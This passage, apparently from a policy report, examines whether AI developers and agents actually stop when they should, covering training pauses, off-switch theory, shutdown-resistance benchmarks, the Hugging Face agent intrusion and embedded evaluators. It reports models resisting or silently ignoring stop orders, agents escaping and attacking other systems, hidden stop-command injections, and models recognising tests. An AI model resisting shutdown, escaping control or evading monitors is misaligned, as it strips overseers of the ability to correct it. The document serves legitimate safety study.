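The November delay is the best evidence for self-restraint, because Anthropic says no incident or credible threat of one prompted it and the sacrifice was considerable. Amodei describes the leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the gap is three months, a six-week delay is almost half of it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that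 the company moved staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to projects such as alignment. Johnson adds that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

Even this delay has a possible commercial benefit. Anthropic announced it eleven days after going public in a share offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nolan thinks the two companies are now competing to look attentive to safety without falling so far behind that customers leave. If a pause improves a company's reputation, that offsets some of the harm from the lost weeks. The pause may still be sincere, but it doesn't show whether the company would stop if doing so hurt its business and the public couldn't see it.

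Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, a claim that would be easier to assess with figures. He also writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, but this situation has not arisen.

OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its own researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also had an outside reason to look careful, because the decision became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

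Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the August pause as a good sign, because a company was giving itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that it was a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. Toner and Adler don't really disagree, since the pauses show that developers sometimes stop, and Adler's complaint is that nobody can predict when they will.

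### Buttons that nobody pressed

People sometimes fail to stop a system even when they have no commercial reason to hesitate. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button beside him. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

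Indifference is only part of the explanation. Perez cites research on video of public conflicts in several countries, where at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. At Davis, some people tried to help but apparently didn't think of the button. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press it. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. One later case can't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that people are more likely to use a stop if they have been told they may use it.

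Pilots are supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again, when a landing approach is unstable. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or off its path when it is already close to the ground. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

The comparison with pilots is the most worrying one for AI developers, because pilots have the training, the authority and a clear rule, and their own lives are at stake. Most approaches that pilots continue against the rule still end in a safe landing, so crews come to believe the rule is too cautious. A developer that trains past a warning sign and sees nothing bad happen would draw the same conclusion. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

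Sometimes people don't realise when they should stop a system. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms sounded in the control room, but operators blamed a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. A toxic gas release killed four workers. Anthropic found a milder case in its own training. Human reviewers with the authority to act sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the reviewers were protecting a launch date.

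### Giving every worker the authority to stop

Some dangerous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. The idea is attractive for AI development because the engineer watching a training run may see trouble long before an executive does.

Formal authority to stop work doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority in 2010. On the day of the blowout, a test of the well gave abnormal pressure readings, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and continued. Eleven people died. US rules now require offshore operators to give all their workers the authority to stop work and to protect them from reprisals, but a worker still has to be confident enough to interrupt a costly job on uncertain evidence.

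Workers on Toyota's assembly lines need less confidence to stop the line. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, a small and ordinary act that calls a team leader. The line stops unless they fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station.

OpenAI adopted a similar default in August. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In OpenAI's account, people have to carry out the pause, though Nolan describes it as automatic. The rule is still an improvement, because staff no longer need to prove danger before stopping. But despite the new default, the run in the September escape continued for about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert, well past the intended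 time for a pause.

Allowing more people to stop a system also leads to more needless stops. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. AI companies have less reason to fear pranks because they know who their employees are and can log every stop. Honest mistakes would be the main problem, but if a company regularly saves copies of a model, a mistaken pause in training might waste only a few hours.

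### What protects an employee who refuses

US law protects some refusals to work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule that protects such workers from retaliation. The rule applies when workers reasonably believe that the task could kill or seriously injure them, have no time to get the danger fixed through ordinary channels, and have asked the employer to fix it where possible.

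This right would rarely help someone at an AI company. An engineer who is asked to launch a risky training run is not in danger, and the people it might harm are elsewhere. The right also covers only the worker's own task, so if the engineer refused to launch the run, a colleague could still do it.

California's refinery rule comes closer to what AI staff would need. Since October 2017, it has let any employee recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge order one, because of danger from the process itself. No AI law copies this rule. An equivalent for AI would let anyone on the team recommend stopping a training run and let the engineer on duty stop it without calling an executive.

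Employees of AI companies have more legal protection for reporting dangers than for refusing work. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who doesn't manage safety risks may not be protected, even if that engineer is the first to see the problem. Anthropic's staff gained some further protection when the company went public, because US law shields employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which might include misleading investors about safety.

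Employees who refuse to take part in something have narrower legal protection. California's general labour law protects them if it is illegal, but very few laws make a dangerous training run illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so an employee who refused to help break one might be protected. An employee who refused to help Anthropic break one of its promises to delay would probably have a weaker claim, because those promises are in a voluntary policy.

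Employees of leading AI companies also have power because rivals want to hire them. Several senior safety and ethics staff had left OpenAI by August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Demand from rivals gives well-known researchers real influence, but it is little use to someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on staying. A company may also become less cautious as its most worried staff leave.

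### The record that would settle it

Published pauses can't show how often developers stop when they should, because outsiders don't know how many times a trigger was met or an employee recommended a stop. Companies would have to log each occasion as it happened, before anyone knew how it would turn out. The entry would include the evidence, who could have acted, what they decided, how long they took, and what happened afterwards to the person who raised the concern.

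The log would need to include how long each stop would delay work, since a company can have a high overall stopping rate without ever stopping in the cases that matter, where the delay would be long. Suppose a company meets 40 triggers in a year. Stopping would take a few hours in 36 of them and several months in the other four. If the company stops in 34 of the short cases and none of the long ones, its overall rate is 85%.

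Costly triggers are rare, so it would take years to gather enough evidence about one company. A company that ignored one costly trigger in four would still have a 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% chance of acting on ten in a row. Pooling several developers' records would be faster, if they all defined a trigger the same way. A company that ignored a warning might also leave it out of its logs, so embedded evaluators could check the logs against internal messages and training records.

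The most informative entries would be refusals to proceed that nobody outside the developer had noticed or asked for, made while a rival was about to release something better. If evaluators found several of these and few cases where a developer ignored a trigger for stopping, the case for trusting developers to stop their own systems would be much stronger. If they found that, when stopping put them at a disadvantage, developers did it only after public incidents or pressure from officials, that would be a good reason to give the decision to someone else.

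## Does a stop take effect once it is ordered?

An AI system may keep running even when people are willing to stop it, as OpenAI's escaping agent did in September when an automatic shutdown failed. An agent may continue because the order to stop reached only part of it, or because the model at its centre didn't comply.

### Six places to halt an agent

A model on its own only produces output, and some of that output is a request, such as an instruction to send an email. A separate program carries out the request, using the passwords and accounts its owner has given it. Perez points out that a model's objection to shutdown therefore has no effect unless the program acts on it. The program is ordinary software, so people can stop it by ordinary means, such as cancelling a password or cutting a connection.

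Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agent. None of them stops everything:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What it leaves running or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Stops new output | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, or use another tool or route |
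| The program's server | The organisation using the agent, or a cloud company | Shuts the program down | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with some actions already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processors | Export controls affect who can buy chips, not what existing chips are doing |
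| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Switches off the equipment | Logs may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

Suppose an agent that buys stock for a chain of shops starts ordering thousands of unwanted fridges. If the model's provider cuts off the model, the agent's program may still send the orders in its queue. If the chain closes one purchasing account, the program may try another supplier. If the cloud company shuts down the server it runs on, the ordering stops, but suppliers still have the earlier orders and may be loading their lorries. Someone has to cancel those orders one by one, because a halt at any of the six sites can't recall a message, a payment or a changed record.

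The chain also has to persuade the model's provider and the cloud company to do some of this, perhaps in the middle of the night. Perez compares the problem to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to work together voluntarily to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

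The law does little to ensure that a stop takes effect. None of the instruments that Perez surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. It would also require them to preserve the weights and the system's records during a stop. But the bill doesn't set the order of these measures, and it doesn't cover chips or power. Chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence would fill part of that gap.

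A developer testing its own agents has an easier job, because it usually controls the first four sites or can instruct the cloud company that does.

### The off-switch game

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and almost any other task is also easier to finish while the machine is running.

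*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the model, a machine considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The machine aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and the machine doesn't. The machine's three choices are worth:

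act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

defer to a perfect human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is worth 4 more for the machine than acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Disabling the switch would therefore leave the machine worse off.

Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, some good actions get blocked and some bad ones go ahead. Deferring is then worth:

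0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the machine does better by following its own guess. The limit gets much tighter as the machine becomes more confident:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better while human error is below |
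|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

A machine that assigns a 99% probability to its own choice being right would override a person who is right 98% of the time. Overriding the person is the better choice if the machine's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a machine can be confident and wrong, and it then has the least incentive to allow a shutdown when one is most needed.

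Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, so mistakes do less harm in their model than in this example. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also considers people who are not fully rational, and finds that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what those people want. This uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer.

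Designers can't solve this by making a machine as unsure as possible, because it would be bad at choosing what to propose, and more so the more options it had. The model also assumes that the machine aims at the human's good and that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. If it could learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

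### Designs that would accept a stop

A machine may also learn from earlier interruptions, which the off-switch game leaves out because it has only one round. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, staff shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted. A more capable robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

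Their remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns. Two standard learning methods show the difference:

Q-learning: value of an action = reward now + discounted value of the best next action

Sarsa: value of an action = reward now + discounted value of the next action actually taken

Q-learning doesn't count the action that staff forced the robot to take next, so the interruption doesn't make going outside look worse. Sarsa counts the forced action, but a small change to the method corrects this.

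The proof assumes that the designers gave the robot the right rewards. For these two methods, it also assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and that the robot keeps trying every action. To leave room for this exploration, the button can't always work at first. The chance that pressing it takes effect only approaches certainty over time, so it may fail to stop a dangerous robot early in training.

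Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust behaviour directly, the type developers mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes one family of these, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. Groups of agents are even harder to make safely interruptible, because one agent may learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that the original result doesn't naturally extend to such groups.

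*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's first theorem, which starts from an agent's preferences and rests on six assumptions. One is that the agent's preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another is that it cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better result with the button unpressed, and will cause the press if it expects a worse one. Perez adds that some useful qualities in an agent, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to interfere.

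The theorem shows designers what they would have to change. Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, but still prefer good work to bad among runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to do its job well in whatever time it had, without giving anything up to get more time. The theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes the agent has a preference about whether someone presses the button. Developers would still have to train these preferences into a model and check that they lasted.

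Another approach is to penalize the agent for ignoring a stop. If it earns 2,000 points for finishing a task and loses 1,000 for ignoring a stop, it still gains by ignoring the stop. Even a million-point penalty would fail if the task were worth more than that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so obeying a stop must take absolute priority over every task. Perez notes that even this works only if the surrounding systems can cope with the sudden halt.

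Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, turns the problem round and makes shutdown the AI's main goal, with useful work as its second. The AI runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger enclosure around both. A weak AI can't reach the switch, so it settles for the work. An AI that is becoming dangerously capable gets out, reaches the switch and turns itself off, much as a safety valve opens under high pressure. Conitzer's informal proof that nobody would then build a dangerous AI makes four assumptions:

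1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the switch.
2. Developers test a model between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That model goes straight to the switch.
4. Developers then stop building stronger models.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. Abilities might jump past the middle level, or a model trained to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it had finished its work. The last assumption is about people, and a company that had lost a valuable product might just strengthen the inner enclosure and try again. Customers who depended on the AI could also suffer if it found the switch after years of service.

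### What agents do when someone asks them to stop

In experiments designed to make a shutdown conflict with a task, several frontier models have interfered with the shutdown to finish the task, some in most runs. Perez warns that these results show that models can resist shutdown but don't show how often they do. He cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

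In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that models failed to stop much less often in ordinary programming work. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what the model did next. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing that the request came from its operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on a set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

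A rate of 0.8% is reassuring for one agent but less so for a large group. If a company ran 1,200 agents and each had a 0.8% chance of carrying on after being ordered to stop, it could expect about 10 of them to do so (1,200 × 0.008 = 9.6).

On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most models that carried on issued the next command without announcing that they were continuing, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them. Some treated the request to stop as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

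In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, or roughly one test in 120 (0.014 × 0.61 ≈ 0.0085). Some failures were milder than they sound. In 18.5% of those with a recorded reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

The tests cover only software work and measure how an agent responds once a request has arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of asking would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues tested models with goals that people had given them, and a model that had picked up a harmful goal in training might resist more.

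### Stop commands from the wrong person

An agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger was using its owner's display name. Anyone who can plausibly pose as the operator can exploit such an agent's obedience.

Biyani and colleagues tested this fault by hiding stop requests in files and search results that the agents read during their work. The agents had no way to check signatures in these tests, and the right response was to ignore the request. The results for the command-line tasks show how the two faults can trade off:

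| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

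Without signatures, Gemini usually obeyed both genuine and hidden requests, while Qwen often ignored the genuine ones and never obeyed the hidden ones. Fable 5 was nearly as hard to fool as Qwen, and with signatures it obeyed every genuine request in these tasks. Being able to verify requests seems to let a model be wary of strangers' requests without ignoring its operator's. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests without signatures used fewer positions and only 32 hidden requests per model.

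A digital signature is a code that the operator computes from a message with a secret key. Only someone with that key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Orseau and Armstrong suggested in 2016 that a digitally signed message could trigger an interruption. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, though, the model decided whether to check the signature and whether to obey. Perez wants separate software to check the signature and carry out the command, so that the agent can neither judge whether a valid command binds it nor disable that software. Such software could have halted the models that confirmed a request and carried on.

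A signature shows whose key produced a command, but not whether the key's owner may stop that job. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview ended every user's test jobs after a real researcher asked it to end only one. The system therefore also needs a record of which jobs each person may stop. Someone could also steal a key, and an operator who lost theirs could be locked out in an emergency.

As a compromise, an agent could pause briefly on an unverified request but require a signature for anything lasting. In the display-name case, a pause would have done little harm, and most of the damage came from deleted files and lost privileges. The compromise would work better for an agent that writes reports than for one that guards a network, because an attacker could leave the network unguarded by pausing the agent repeatedly.

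Sometimes the person who needs to stop an agent doesn't control it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests whether a defender can halt a hostile agent by placing a signal in the material it reads. The best method had a halt rate of 98% in one set-up using Grok-4.3 and 83% in another using GPT-5.2. This could help the target of an attack, but it relies on agents responding to people who don't control them, so developers who teach agents to ignore unsigned commands may weaken this defence.

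### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents noticed an intrusion by other AI agents and had to stop it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the incident the week before OpenAI publicly named its models as the cause on 21 July.

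Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems, but it had no control over the computers running them. It would have needed to know where those computers were to ask for the agents to be halted there. Agents working at machine speed can do a lot in four days, and these could have turned to other targets in that time.

The first public accounts also understated how much there was to stop. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described a single agent. By late August, investigators had counted about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which had joined the attack. Halting one agent does little if the others already have what it learned, and Perez notes that the agents' means of communicating with one another was another place to interrupt them, one missing from his list of six.

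According to OpenAI's technical report, the earlier warning signs included unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. The company had switched off certain safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full abilities. It says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Testing a model without its usual restrictions makes sense, but monitoring can stay on without hiding what the model can do.

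OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that an agent has no safe way to exit. An agent that can report failure and end the task has an alternative to looking for forbidden ways to succeed. This option doesn't replace a stop imposed from outside, but it could reduce how often one is needed.

OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents. In September detection worked well, but the shutdown didn't. Improving one step doesn't fix the next, so a company has to test each one.

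### Rules that tell models to accept shutdown

Developers have also written shutdown rules for their models. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It ranks human control above finishing a task, which is close to the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues call for.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has barred them from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. The October 2026 revision relies more on general values and leaves more to the models' judgement, subject to human oversight. Under the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude, the model should not undermine people's ability to pause it or shut it down. Claude may object openly, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage.

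These rules address one of Thornley's assumptions, that an agent doesn't mind tampering with its button. A model that had fully absorbed such a rule would avoid tampering even when it expected tampering to bring a better result. But it is hard to know whether a model has absorbed the rule. Microsoft hadn't yet used its draft in training, so the draft couldn't have changed any model's behaviour. Conitzer warns that training can produce a model that seems to pursue the right objective but does so only in the situations its developers check.

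Direct instructions aren't fully reliable either. Perez reports that in one set of experiments, most models became more likely to resist when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's messages. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested also had explicit instructions about stopping, but some carried on after verifying the request. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, from two companies with written rules, failed to stop in at most 0.3% of those tests in any setting. The rules may have helped, but the study didn't compare models trained with and without them.

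Perez finds that none of the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use to manage severe risks commits the developer to building systems that people can interrupt. Under Microsoft's older Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, developers should explain when and how to interrupt a system and how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere, but the standard assumes that someone has built the means to do so.

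Testing whether a model follows its rules is harder if the model can recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher, while the recorded developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The 1.4% failure rate from the developer sessions is therefore probably a better guide to everyday behaviour than the benchmark results, although these scores don't measure whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

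## Can reviewers see enough, early enough?

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so reviewers need to see more than test scores. In autumn 2026, two developers gave outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

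A practical reason Anthropic gives for letting reviewers in is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help attackers, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Reviewers can read the private material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as the company allows.

### What a reviewer has to see

A reviewer needs training records, evaluation results, incident records, details of internal deployment and safeguards, and some measure of how much research is done by AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorted such facts into means, motive and opportunity to assess whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

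Evaluation results show reviewers what a model can do, provided they also know the test conditions. A model that fails a two-hour test may succeed with two days and better tools. Training records help reviewers judge what the model may be inclined to do, because they show which behaviour scored well. If the tasks rewarded cheating, a reviewer has reason to expect cheating elsewhere. Incident records show what the model did outside tests.

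A model's opportunity to misbehave depends on how many copies of it are running, which accounts and machines they can reach, and what the monitoring software would catch. Reviewers need more than a written description of the safeguards to assess this. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

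The amount of research done by AI affects how long the other evidence stays useful. If models start to improve twice as fast, a risk assessment that was good for six months may be good for three.

METR designed its review to happen periodically rather than wait for public releases, which suits models that companies use internally first. The reporting required by California's SB 53 is slower. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its System Card came out, so a model could enter internal use and reach customers between two summaries.

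### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. The company can require redactions but can't veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

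Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, but it can't halt a training run, keep a model out of internal use or block a release.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was METR's first large study with this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units companies use to charge for model use.

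METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

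In an October 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. The new redactions may be justified too, since methods for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if more people had them. But the redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's judgement, so they have to trust it.

The access did reveal a disagreement. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the confidential version. Its best estimate there was slightly under two, which it suspected was too high, but it accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

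METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This finding matters because doubling the pace of progress is one of the two ways to reach the threshold on which Anthropic's promises of delay depend. The public did not learn of METR's view until it was published on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models, though Anthropic may have heard it sooner.

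Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

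METR's record partly answers the charge of friendliness. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence for it had since appeared. The objection about authority is harder to answer, even if METR is candid, because only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from withdrawing METR's access.

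### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The November agreements are narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team that has "scoped rules of access" and will look for models that try to subvert human control. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

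| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, saved copies from training, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
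| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, and many transcripts | One report, on released models only, with possible redactions |
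| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its researchers use the company's own analysis platform inside OpenAI | Lessons as the work goes on; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four can stop anything. Transluce has the most direct access to a body that can halt a release, the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it directly. The committee still decides how to respond.

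Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which matter most for early warning. The committee could therefore receive a worrying report about an unreleased model while the public sees only a reassuring one about its predecessor.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees can tell reviewers what they are missing. If an OpenAI employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

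Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees in such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, but without those logs it would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. This is a decent protection, although readers still wouldn't learn that the monitor had been off.

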